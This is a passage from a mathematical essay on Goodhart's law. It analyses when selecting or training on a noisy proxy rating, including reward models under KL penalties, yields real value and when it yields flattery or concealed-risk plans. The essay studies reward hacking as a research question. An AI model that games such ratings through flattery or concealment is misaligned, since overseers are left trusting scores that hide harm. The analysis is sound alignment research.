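| −h(t) to h(t) | F̄ is so flat that all these options pass at nearly the same rate, so V keeps its original distribution | Yes, since the comparison needs the same F̄ for every v |
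| h(t) to t − h(t) | V and X would both have to be fairly large, which is much rarer than X being very large alone | Yes, since otherwise large values of V and X could occur together |
| Above t − h(t) | V would have to reach almost t by itself, and its tail is too light | No, since the bound only uses the fact that no probability exceeds 1 |

The third range is the hardest to bound. An option in this range passes only if V and X both exceed h(t) and add up to more than t. Kwa and colleagues compare this with two independent errors that meet the same conditions. If the error is subexponential, the probability of that event becomes negligible relative to F̄(t). But the integral also contains a factor v, which can be almost as large as t, and their bound omits a term of order t/h(t) that grows without limit. The theorem still holds, because the same comparison works with v·f(v) in place of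 f(v). The fourth condition ensures that the tail of this function is also lighter than that of X.

Two power laws show why the fourth condition requires more than a linear factor. Suppose P(X > t) falls as t⁻² and P(V > t) as t^(−2.5), so V's tail is lighter by only a factor of √t. Of the options that score above 10,000, roughly 1% do so because of high true value and the rest because of high error. That 1% have true values of 10,000 or more, so they add about 100 to the average. As t grows, such options become a smaller share of the high scorers but add more to the average, so average true value goes to infinity even though a typical high scorer is no better than a random option. If P(V > t) fell faster than t⁻³, their contribution would shrink to zero.

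The theorem also holds with X and V swapped. If V is subexponential and the tail of X is lighter by more than a linear factor, the average error of the top scorers returns to the average for the whole pool, and all the extra score is true value.

Kwa and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating best of n with independent V and X, for n up to 65,536. They drew V from a normal distribution or from a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has power-law tails, and gave V twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal error, average true value rose throughout. With log-normal or t-distributed error, it rose and then began to fall, at an n of about 100 to 1,000 in five of the six combinations and at a much larger n in the sixth. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, average true value never rose clearly above its starting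 level.

One of those five declines, with V drawn from a t distribution and X from a log-normal, must eventually reverse. The t distribution has the heavier tail, so the exchanged version of Theorem 5 applies and average true value goes to infinity. If the simulation used a rescaled standard log-normal, the recovery would begin only when n exceeds 10³⁰. For any n that someone could draw, the shape of the two distributions over their ordinary range matters more than which tail is heavier in the limit.

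Statisticians studied a close relative of Theorem 5 decades earlier. They treat V as an unknown quantity with a prior distribution and U as a noisy observation of it, and they examine what happens when the observation conflicts strongly with the prior. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, credit A. P. Dawid in 1973 and O'Hagan in 1979 with conditions for rejecting either the observation or the prior in favour of the other. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) traces this line of research, known as resolution of conflict, up to recent regression models. When the noise has the heavier tail, an extreme observation leaves the estimate of V near its prior mean. This protects a statistician's estimate from a single faulty reading, but it also means that an overseer who picks the plan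 with an extremely high rating should expect its true value to be close to average.

A limit on how fast the proxy score grows does not prevent this outcome. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study proxy rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to scale. They prove that the expected reward of best of n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ) and conclude that this mitigates catastrophic Goodhart effects. But their bound is on the proxy score U, not the true value V. An error whose tail shrinks exactly like e^(−x^θ), with θ below 1, is subexponential. If V is normal and independent of this error, Theorem 5 applies, and the gain in true value disappears no matter how slowly the proxy score grows.

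### Correlation among the top scores

El-Mhamdi and Hoang measure the effect of selection differently. They keep the fraction α of options with the highest scores and calculate the correlation between U and V within that group. If it is near zero, they speak of a weak Goodhart's law, and if it is negative, of a strong one. For independent error they obtain the following results as α goes to zero:

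| True value V | Error X | Correlation of U and V in the top α | Average V in the top α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Exactly 0 once the threshold passes 1 | Constant, below 1 |
| Normal | Normal | Positive, falls to 0 very slowly | Grows without limit |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Becomes negative, then returns to 0 | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Goes to 1 | Grows without limit |

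In the first row, the plateau is lower when the error is larger. The top scorers have an average true value of 0.90 if the average error is a tenth of the range of V, but only 0.58 if it equals the whole range.

When true value and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value falls as selection gets stricter, but average true value keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that among the top fraction α of scores, the correlation shrinks roughly as 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true value. With ε = 0.5, the correlation is 0.89 in the whole pool, 0.53 in the top 1% and 0.35 in the top millionth, while average true value rises from 0 to 2.4 and then 4.4 standard deviations. The correlation falls because the top scores are close together, so the small differences between them carry little information about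 true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it the benign Goodhart's law when the correlation vanishes but true value rises.

The power-law error in the third row produces a strong Goodhart's law, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe as harmful to the goal. The good and bad plans show how this is compatible with the result that selection can't hurt under independence. With the power-law error 1/x², an error known to exceed x averages 2x. At a threshold of 10, a good plan needs an error of at least 9, so those that pass have an average error of 18 and an average rating of 19. A bad plan needs an error of at least 11, so those that pass have an average error of 22 and a higher average rating, 21. Yet 60% of the plans that pass are good, compared with 50% of the pool.

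The negative relation holds within the group that passes, while the no-harm result compares that group with the whole pool. Raising the threshold from 10 to 100 is worse than stopping at 10, because it cuts the share of good plans from 60% to 51%, but it can't take the share below 50%.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the general formula behind this. If the density of the error falls as x^(−k), then for thresholds high enough that every option needs a large error to pass,

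$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid U\ge t,\,V=v]=t+\frac{t-v}{k-2},$$

which decreases as v rises. For a uniform V and a very small error, the correlation just above the highest possible true value can be as low as about −0.5, when k is near 4.

If the true value V also has a power-law tail, the downturn can come much later. In an example with k = 3.5 for the error, k = 7 for V and ε = 1/256, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a strong Goodhart effect only when selection keeps about one option in four million.

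Their theorem for two power laws gets a sign wrong. It gives a negative correlation whenever the error has the heavier tail, but the correlation is positive if the two exponents differ by less than 1. When they differ by less than 2, the correlation depends on a constant that the paper states is positive, but by the paper's own formula that constant is negative for differences below 1. This agrees with the fourth condition of Theorem 5, because a difference of 1 between the exponents is exactly a linear factor between the tails. Average true value keeps growing if the difference is less than 1. If the difference is greater, average true value falls back towards its starting level and the correlation is negative.

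El-Mhamdi and Hoang have only numerical results for a uniform V and a log-normal error, and they treat these with caution. In their plot, average true value rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. Theorem 5 implies that the average must eventually return to 0.5, because a log-normal error is subexponential and V is bounded. The second rise is therefore either temporary or a numerical artefact.

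Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for a worse outcome, in which optimising the proxy drives expected true value to its minimum. An independent error can't produce this, because expected true value then never falls below the pool's average. In their example, the size of the error depends on true value.

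## What changes when the error depends on true value

If an overseer rates good work reliably but bad work erratically, the errors depend on true value, even if they average zero for both kinds of work. Selecting for high ratings can then lower the average true value, which can't happen with independent error. The average can fall even when the errors are normally distributed, so heavy tails aren't necessary.

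### Unequal spread

Take the pool of good (V = +1) and bad (V = −1) plans again, and let the error be normal with mean zero at both levels, but with a standard deviation of 1 for good plans and 2 for bad ones. The t − 1 points of error that a good plan needs to pass a threshold of t are then t − 1 of its standard deviations, but the t + 1 points that a bad plan needs are only (t + 1)/2 of its standard deviations. The first row of the table gives the average true value of the plans that pass, and the other rows give it for other spreads:

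| SD of error, good plans | SD of error, bad plans | Correlation of U and V | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.997 | almost 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.99 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

In the first row, mild selection helps. The average peaks at 0.52 with a threshold near 0.9, which keeps about a third of the plans. At a threshold of 3, the benefit is gone. At 5, only about one plan in 1,400 passes, and nearly all the plans that pass are bad.

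The second row differs from the first only in that the overseer makes larger errors about good plans. Her ratings are less accurate and correlate less with true value, but strict selection on them works. Very high ratings mostly come from large errors, so good plans can only rank near the top if she sometimes overrates them as much as she overrates bad ones.

When the spreads are swapped, as in the last row, dependence helps, and strict selection does slightly better than it would if all the errors had a standard deviation of 1. The first and last rows have the same correlation, and the error is unbiased in both, so the overseer could not tell from the correlation or the bias whether strict selection will help her or ruin her choice.

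The more the spreads differ, the lower the threshold at which the harm appears. If the standard deviation of the error is 1 for good plans and s for bad ones, the two groups pass at equal rates when the threshold t = (s + 1)/(s − 1). With s = 1.5 this threshold is 5, which about one plan in 32,000 passes. With s = 1.1 it is 21, far too high for any search to find a plan that passes. A slight difference in spread may therefore never matter in practice, even though it reverses the result in the limit.

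Training with a KL penalty has the same problem. With a penalty coefficient of β, the optimal policy's weight e^(U/β) on options with true value v and a normal error of standard deviation σ has an average of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{v}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\right).$$

If σ is the same for all options, the second term cancels. Otherwise it dominates as β goes to zero, because it grows as 1/β², while the first term grows only as 1/β. With the spreads in the first row, average true value is tanh(1/β − 3/(4β²)). As β falls, this average peaks at 0.32 at β = 1.5, returns to zero at β = 0.75 and reaches −0.76 at β = 0.5.

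### Where the error's tail is thickest

El-Mhamdi and Hoang state the general rule: as selection gets stricter, it tends to pick the levels of true value at which the error has the thickest tail. An option with true value v passes a threshold t with probability

$$P(X\ge t-v\mid V=v).$$

A higher v reduces the error an option needs to reach t by a fixed amount, but a thicker error tail can give it an advantage that grows without limit as t rises. With normal errors, once t is high enough, nearly all the options that reach it come from the level of v with the largest error standard deviation, or from the highest such level if several tie.

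The same formula shows that selection can't hurt, even when the error depends on true value, at any threshold where the chance of passing never falls as true value rises. The argument is the same as under independence. In the table, the first row meets this condition up to t = 3, and the last row meets it from t = −3 upwards.

Sometimes the tails differ only in scale, and then no level wins outright. Suppose that for large x the chance of an error above x is about k(v)/x² at level v. The passing rates at two levels then settle at the ratio of their k's, and

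$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U\ge t]\;\to\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[V\,k(V)]}{\mathbb{E}[k(V)]}.$$

If bad plans have errors twice as large as good plans, their k is four times as large, and the average true value approaches (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. With normal errors, it approaches −1. Heavy-tailed errors do more damage than normal errors when the error is independent of true value, but they do less here because good plans remain a non-negligible share of the plans with very large errors.

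### Kwa's counterexample

In the discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, one of the post's authors guessed that catastrophic Goodhart might not occur if the error had a light tail at every level of true value. Thomas Kwa replied with a counterexample in which true value V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of V, but Kwa wrote that he thought the average true value would still go to zero as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues repeat the example in a footnote to their paper, where they state this result as fact.

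The limit is 1. An option outside the noisy band has no error, so it passes only if V is at least t, and the chance of that shrinks like e^(−t²/2). An option inside the band can also pass because of error, and that chance shrinks more slowly, like e^(−(t − v)²/8). For large t, nearly all the options that pass therefore come from the band.

They are not a random sample of it. The share of survivors with true value v is roughly proportional to

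$$e^{-v^2/2}\cdot e^{-(t-v)^2/8}\;\propto\;e^{\,tv/4-5v^2/8}.$$

The term tv/4 favours higher values of v, and more strongly as t grows. The survivors crowd towards the upper edge of the band at V = 1, and their average is about 1 − 4/t for large t. It gets there slowly:

| Threshold t | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average V, noise only where −1 ≤ V ≤ 1 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
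| Average V, same noise at every V | 0.49 | 0.98 | 2.09 | 4.05 | 20.0 |

With a limit of 1, selection still leaves the overseer better off than a random choice would, so the example isn't a case of catastrophic Goodhart. It would be one if the band ran from −1 to 0, because the band's upper edge would then equal the pool's average.

Kwa's main point still holds after the correction. If the same noise applied at every level of V, the error would be independent and average true value would grow without bound. Removing the error from the best and worst options makes the measure more accurate but caps the gain at 1. He concludes that light-tailed error succeeds "for the wrong reason" under independence, because success depends on the measure overrating excellent options as much as poor ones.

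If the band where the overseer makes errors is moved to plans with low true value, a high threshold selects harmful plans instead of only capping the benefit. Suppose she rates every plan exactly unless its true value lies between −3 and −2, where her error again has a variance of 4. Only 2.1% of plans are in this band, and her ratings have a correlation of 0.96 with true value. At a threshold of 3, the plans that pass have an average true value of 2.9. At 4, which one plan in 20,000 passes, the average is 1.9. At 5, which one in 300,000 passes, it is −1.6, and it approaches −2 as the threshold rises further. If she checked her ratings on a random sample of a hundred plans, she would see about two from the band.

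### Unlimited harm from an unbiased overseer

The harm in these examples is limited. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* includes an exercise on removing that limit by constructing an evaluator who is unbiased at every level of true value but whose favourite plans are worse than random ones. In the solution, the error for bad plans is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size grows quickly as plans get worse.

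For example, let V have the density ½e^(−|v|), which is symmetric about zero. The overseer rates every plan with V ≥ 0 exactly. If V is negative, her error is either plus or minus v² + |v|, so half of these plans receive a rating of v². A plan can then pass a threshold t in two ways:

| How the plan passes | Share of the pool | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| It is good enough, with V ≥ t | ½e^(−t) | t + 1 |
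| It is bad enough, with V ≤ −√t, and the error is positive | ¼e^(−√t) | −(√t + 1) |

Since √t grows more slowly than t, bad plans eventually make up most of those that pass. Average true value is 0.67 at t = 1 and −1.3 at t = 4. At t = 100, a threshold that one plan in 88,000 passes, it is −11. According to the appendix, the same strategy works for any distribution of V that has a finite mean and no lower limit, as long as the errors grow fast enough.

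This overseer makes absurdly large errors about terrible plans. A follow-up exercise, given without a solution, is therefore to find an example in which the variance of the error is at most 1 at every level of V. One answer is to make the large errors rare. For a plan with true value v, let a = v² + |v|. If a is at least 1, let the error be +a or −a with a probability of 1/(2a²) each, and zero the rest of the time. Its variance is then exactly 1. Only about one plan in a billion now passes a threshold of 100, but the average true value of those that do is still below −10. The error is also bounded at each level of V, so its tail there is as light as possible.

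El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a theorem of this kind with power-law errors. In their setting V is never positive, and −V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. At every level the error has mean zero and the same variance, ε². Half the time it takes a single negative value, which balances the mean, and half the time it comes from a power law whose density falls as x^(−k), with

$$k=4+\frac{1}{1-v}.$$

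The exponent k is 5 for the best options (v = 0) and approaches 4 for the worst, so worse options have slightly thicker tails. Expected true value goes to minus infinity, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call infinite Goodhart.

In the proof, passing the threshold multiplies the density of options at v = −h by a factor that behaves like e^(−ln t/(1 + h)). The product of this factor and the original density, e^(−h), peaks where (1 + h)² = ln t, so a typical option that passes has a true value of about 1 − √(ln t). This falls without bound as t rises, but so slowly that the limit is a poor guide to how much harm an optimiser will do. At a threshold of a million standard deviations of the error, which fewer than one option in 10²⁰ would pass, the average true value is about −3.5, compared with −1 in the whole pool. By contrast, the normal errors in the first table do serious damage at thresholds that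 one plan in a thousand passes.

These constructions are contrived. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that unlimited harm was considered, but no simple assumption about dependence was found that would produce it. The constructions show that such an assumption is easy to write down, but finding one that describes a real measure is harder.

One of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations is closer to practice. In each of 100 rounds, a recommendation algorithm shows a user content represented by a number. The user then asks for a higher or lower number, and the algorithm moves in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. The user's taste is a weighted average of an innate preference and everything they have seen so far. They are more satisfied the closer the content is to their current taste. The proxy score is the total satisfaction of a simulated user whose innate preference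 has a weight of 50. The real user's innate preference has a weight of only 5, so past content changes their taste much more than the designers expect.

Out of 100,000 algorithms with different initial step sizes, the one with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the highest true value was 56,539. The correlation between proxy score and true value across the algorithms was 0.8. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard this as suggestive but not compelling evidence about real systems.

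El-Mhamdi and Hoang also describe how limits on the score can make the error depend on true value, V. If the overseer's ratings run from 1 to 10, a plan with a true value of −1,000 has an error of at least 1,001, so the positive tail of the error mirrors the negative tail of V. They suggest that the damage would then depend mostly on whether V has the thicker tail on its good or its bad side, but they call this speculative because their theorems about tails assume independence. The danger here depends on how often terrible plans receive a 10, which is hard to judge from the size of the error because a terrible plan has nearly the same error whether it is rated 1 or 10.

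### When dependence only shifts the average error

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that if true value and error are both light-tailed, dependence doesn't change the nature of the Goodhart effect. But both are also light-tailed in the example with unequal spreads, where dependence turns a gain into a loss. The conclusion holds in the case described earlier, where V and X are jointly normal and V has the larger variance. Joint normality lets the error's average change with V but not its spread, so it excludes the kind of dependence that caused the harm in the earlier examples.

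Even in the normal case, it isn't obvious whether a positive covariance helps. Write a for the variance of V, b for that of X and c for their covariance, so that the slope given earlier is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Take a = 4 and b = 1, which allows c to range from −2 to 2:

| Covariance c | V per point of U, (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) | V per standard deviation of U, (a + c)/√(a + b + 2c) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
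| −1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

Whether the measure looks better or worse as c rises from 0 to 1 depends on the unit of comparison. The true value that comes with each point of the score falls from 0.80 to 0.71, but the true value that comes with each standard deviation of selection rises from 1.79 to 1.89.

The two readings differ because a positive covariance spreads the scores out. Good plans gain points and bad plans lose them, so the standard deviation of U grows from 2.24 to 2.65, and one point moves a plan less far up the ranking. The last row shows the extreme case, c = 2, where the error is exactly half the true value and U = 1.5V. The ranking is then perfect, although each point of the score corresponds to only two thirds of a point of true value.

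The effect of a higher covariance depends on whether the overseer fixes the passing score or the share of plans she accepts. If she accepts any plan that scores at least 5, raising c from 0 to 1 lowers the average true value of accepted plans from 4.6 to 4.3, but it also makes her less selective, because 2.9% of plans pass instead of 1.3%. If she always takes the top 1%, the same change raises the average from 4.8 to 5.0. An optimiser that picks the best of a fixed number of candidates also selects a fixed share, so the higher covariance improves its result.

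The second column of figures is the correlation between U and V multiplied by the standard deviation of V. It is lowest at c = −b, which is −1 here, where the error is uncorrelated with the score. As the covariance falls further, the ranking improves again, until at c = −2 the score is exactly half the true value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with exponential distributions in which strong selection drives true value to its minimum. A simple case shows how this can happen. Let V be exponential with mean 1, and let the error at level v be exponential with mean 1/v, so the worst options get the largest errors on average. An option whose true value v is below the threshold t passes with probability e^(−v(t − v)), which is close to 1 if v is close to zero. The average true value of the options that pass rises from 1 at a threshold of 0 to 1.13 at 2, then falls to 0.45 at 5 and 0.10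 at 10, where 9% of options still pass. For large t the average is about 1/(t + 1), so it approaches zero, the lowest value V can take.

In this case the error has a light tail at every level of true value. Across the whole pool, however, P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x), a power law with a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite. Mixing light-tailed errors of different sizes can produce a heavy-tailed distribution, so a heavy tail in the pooled errors doesn't show that any one kind of option has heavy-tailed errors.

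This is a strong Goodhart's law by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition, which is stricter than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's. With the unequal spreads in the first table, the effect already meets the looser definition at a threshold of 2, where good plans that pass have an average rating of 2.5 and bad ones 2.9. The stricter definition requires average true value to approach its minimum, here −1, which happens only at much higher thresholds.

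### Penalties and reward models

Kwa and colleagues prove one result about KL penalties that holds however the error depends on true value. Suppose the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Take a high threshold t and raise the probability of outputs that score above it to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs score more than t, so the average score rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

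$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(U>t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the penalty goes to zero as t rises. A large enough c can then make the average score as high as we like with almost no penalty.

If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't have a much higher average true value. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a high score reflects real improvement. The theorem only shows that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that they aren't the only optimum, and that the policy found depends on the details of training.

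Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues found that optimising small reward models too hard made the true reward fall. The open reward models Kwa and colleagues sampled mostly appeared light-tailed, and if light-tailed error is independent of true value, true value should keep rising with optimisation. They suggest that outputs with high error may trigger features of the reward model that people dislike, which would make error and true value dependent. They allow for other explanations, such as that Gao's reward models had heavy-tailed errors or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open ones.

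How far the true reward falls can help separate these explanations. Independent error can't make it fall below its starting level. If it does fall that far, either error and true value are dependent or training departs from the three models of optimisation.

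## Which properties produce the highest scores

When something gets a very high rating, its true value depends on which properties earned that rating. In the example with sound reasoning, clear writing and flattery, a top-rated plan usually has a fair amount of all three if their distributions have light tails, but an extreme amount of just one if the tails are heavy.

### Many moderate amounts or one extreme amount

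Suppose two independent properties each add one point per unit to a rating, and a plan earns 10 points from them. If both are standard normal, five units of each has about 72 billion times the probability density of ten units of one and none of the other. The normal density is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so the joint density depends only on the sum of the squares, which is 50 for the even split and 100 for the uneven one.

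If the densities of two properties fall as e^(−√z), a high total is more likely to come mostly from one property than equally from both. For a total of 100 points, 100 units of one property has about 63 times the density of 50 units of each, because √100 is 10 while 2√50 is about 14. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that for densities that fall as e^(−z^k), uneven splits are more likely when k is below 1 and even splits when k is above 1. At k = 1, the distribution is exponential and every split of the total has the same density.

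Probability theorists call the heavy-tailed pattern the principle of a single big jump. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) describes it as a defining feature of subexponential distributions and stresses its use in insurance, where one very large claim can ruin a company. The proof in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* uses several lemmas from Foss and colleagues' textbook on these distributions.

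When the properties are normally distributed, each contributes the same share of the points above average at every rating. In the three-property example, flattery's share is two thirds, so true value keeps rising by 0.25 for each additional point of rating.

### The property with the heaviest tail

Now let one property, number k, have a heavier upper tail than all the others, for example a power law while the rest are normal. Assume that every uᵢ is zero or more, since a property that lowers the rating can be replaced by its opposite. A plan then reaches a very high rating almost only by having a huge amount of property k, and its other properties are close to ordinary. So U is roughly uₖZₖ, V is roughly vₖZₖ, and

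$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V\mid U\ge t]}{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U\ge t]}\;\to\;\frac{v_k}{u_k}.$$

The other properties drop out, however much they matter for ordinary plans. In the example, with concealment of risks as a possible fourth property, the limits are:

| Property with the heaviest tail | u | v | True value gained per point of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear writing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
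| Flattery | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Concealment that costs one point per unit | 1 | −1 | −1 |

If all four properties were normally distributed, concealment that lowers true value by this much would still leave the overseer with a small gain of 0.07 per point. If concealment has the heaviest tail, true value falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

In the third row, the limit of zero means only that true value grows more slowly than the rating. Whether average true value also returns to the pool's average depends on how much heavier the tail of flattery is than that of true value. It does return if the tail is heavier by more than a linear factor, as in Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues.

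The size of uₖ affects how soon property k dominates the highest scores, but not whether it does. If the overseer gave only a tenth of a point for each unit of sound reasoning, and reasoning had the heaviest tail, then at high enough ratings plans would gain ten points of true value for every additional point of rating.

A property can decide the outcome at the top while being almost invisible elsewhere. Let reasoning, clear writing and flattery be normal again, and suppose that 999 plans in 1,000 conceal nothing. The remaining plan conceals at least one unit, and the chance that a plan conceals more than z units is 1/(1,000z³). Concealment then accounts for about 0.05% of the variance of the ratings. The table shows what happens as the overseer raises her threshold, in points above the average rating:

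| Threshold | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that pass | 1 in 48 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 7 million |
| Average true value | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | −8 | −28 |

Up to a threshold of 8, concealment barely changes the results. At 12, about three fifths of the plans that pass got their rating through concealment. Concealment is a danger when an optimiser searches through millions of plans, but not when an overseer reads a few thousand.

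Suppose the chance that a property exceeds z units falls as z^(−a) for every property. Then no single property accounts for all the extreme ratings. Property i produces a rating above t when Zᵢ exceeds t/uᵢ, which happens with probability proportional to uᵢ^a. With a = 3, the weights of 1, 1 and 2 become 1, 1 and 8, so flattery accounts for 80% of extreme ratings and the other two properties for 10% each. True value rises by 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15 per point, compared with 0.25 under normality. If the properties are instead log-normal with the same shape and scale, flattery accounts for almost every extreme rating, because the tail falls faster than any power law and the advantage of the property with the largest u keeps growing as t rises.

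### Two heavy-tailed pools with the same correlation

When true value V and error X are heavy-tailed and uncorrelated, the true value that a high score brings still depends on whether they are independent. Suppose that in two pools, V and X each follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tail falls as 1/t³, and X has twice the scale of V. In the first pool, V and X are independent. In the second they are *jointly elliptical*, meaning that their curves of equal density are ellipses. Each pair in the second pool starts as independent normal values for V and X, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and both are then multiplied by the same random factor, which is occasionally very large.

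The distribution of V is the same in both pools, and so is that of X. The ratings correlate with true value at 0.45 in both. But the proportion of V in an extreme rating differs:

- In the independent pool, one of the two must be extreme by itself. With twice the scale and a tail of 1/t³, the error is 2³ = 8 times as likely to be the extreme one. True value is therefore 1/9, or about 0.11, of an extreme U on average.
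- In the elliptical pool, the common factor stretches V and X together and leaves their proportions alone. The average is the normal slope, 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20, at every score.

Averages hide a further difference. For plans rated 100, in units of the scale of V, the two pools look like this:

| Plans rated 100 | Independent | Jointly elliptical |
|---|---|---|
| Average true value | about 11 | 20 |
| True value above 80 | 11% | 2% |
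| True value below −20 | under 0.01% | 6% |

In the independent pool, a top-rated plan is either superb or ordinary. In the elliptical pool, it is better on average but sometimes terrible, because a very large common factor also makes very negative values of V possible. Which pool the overseer would prefer depends on how much harm a terrible plan could do.

The gap between the averages widens as the tails get lighter. The independent pool's figure falls to 1/33 with 5 degrees of freedom and to about 1/1,000 with 10, while the elliptical figure stays at 0.20. At any fixed score, however, the independent pool's figure approaches 0.20 as the degrees of freedom increase, because the t distribution approaches the normal, for which both figures are 0.20. The lower figures apply where a single jump accounts for nearly all of the score, and with more degrees of freedom this happens only at much higher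 scores.

Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open the case in which V and X are dependent and both heavy-tailed. Mathematicians have studied sums of such variables for other purposes. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines when the single big jump principle still holds if the terms are independent only given a common factor. In the elliptical pool it does not hold for V and X, because the common factor makes both large at once.

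A common factor isn't necessary, though. Independent properties can produce the same pattern if they affect V and X in many different proportions. Take four properties with equally heavy tails, falling as 1/z³ in both directions:

| Adds to V | Adds to X | Adds to U | Share of extreme ratings it explains | V per point of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 51% | 0.33 |
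| 0 | 2 | 2 | 42% | 0 |
| −0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2% | −1 |

The covariance of V and X is zero, because the shared property in the second row and the harmful one in the fourth cancel. The error again has twice the spread of true value. With only the first and third properties, V and X would be independent and the average would be 1/9, but with all four it is 0.20. Most of the increase comes from the second property, which the overseer overrates but which has some real worth.

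Each extreme plan still gets its rating from a single jump, but in a property that usually affects both V and X. With a large number of properties spread evenly over all proportions of the two, from purely good to purely proxy-only to harmful, the average is exactly 0.20 for any power law. Real measures may not have such a spread of properties.

### Changing plans instead of choosing them

So far the overseer has chosen among finished plans. Authors who know how she rates can also revise their plans, and then which properties produce the highest scores depends on how hard each is to change instead of how much it varies across the pool.

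Suppose she pays an author b for each point of rating, and raising property i by eᵢ units costs the author eᵢ²/2. The author maximises

$$b\sum_i u_ie_i-\tfrac12\sum_i e_i^2,$$

which gives eᵢ = b·uᵢ. The author puts in effort wherever the rating responds, in proportion to how strongly it responds. The rating rises by b·Σuᵢ² and true value by b·Σuᵢvᵢ. In the three-property example these are 6b and 1.5b, so true value gains 0.25 per point, as it did under selection from normal properties.

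The sums agree because every property in the example has a variance of 1 and takes the same effort to change. If the effort required is eᵢ²/(2kᵢ), so that a higher kᵢ makes property i easier to change, then kᵢ takes the place of Var(Zᵢ). kᵢ and Var(Zᵢ) can differ greatly. For example, a trick that no plan in the pool contains has zero variance and can't affect selection, but an author who discovers it can use it at once.

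The author puts all their effort into one property if each extra unit takes no more time than the last. If an hour adds one unit of any property, the whole effort goes into flattery and true value gains nothing. The reason is the same as for tails. If the time needed grows with the square of the amount, high scores come from a mixture of properties, as they do with normal densities, whereas if it grows linearly or more slowly, they come from an extreme amount of one property.

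Choosing plans and changing them also have different effects when luck influences ratings. If luck replaces flattery in the example, with the same effect on ratings but outside the authors' control, selection still brings 0.25 points of true value per point of rating, because the overseer can't tell lucky plans from good ones. But authors now work only on reasoning and writing, so their effort brings 1.5b/2b = 0.75 points.

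### Distorted incentives

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model how strongly an employer should tie a worker's pay to noisy signals of the worker's efforts. The best linear contract maximises the value produced minus both the worker's cost of effort and a premium for the risk the worker bears. That premium is half the worker's risk aversion times the variance of pay.

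If the overseer's authors can change how much they flatter and there is no random noise, the quantity to maximise is 1.5b − 3b². The best b is 0.25, which equals the true value gained per point of rating. If luck replaces flattery and the authors' risk aversion is 1, effort subtracts b² and risk subtracts 2b², which gives the same quantity and the same best b. Wasted effort and risk are separate reasons to weaken the incentive.

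Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by these two characteristics and analyses how each affects their value and use. In the property model, the angle between the lists of weights in U and V is a natural measure of distortion. Its cosine in the original example is 1.5/√(6 × 1.25), or 0.55, the same as the correlation between rating and true value. If luck replaces flattery, the cosine for the properties that authors control is 0.95, but the correlation is still 0.55. An overseer who judged her ratings by their correlation alone would then underestimate how well they guide effort.

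Incentives can also do harm by rewarding only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills that tests measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and written and oral expression. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main case, a worker's costs depend only on the total attention given to all tasks, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the rest.

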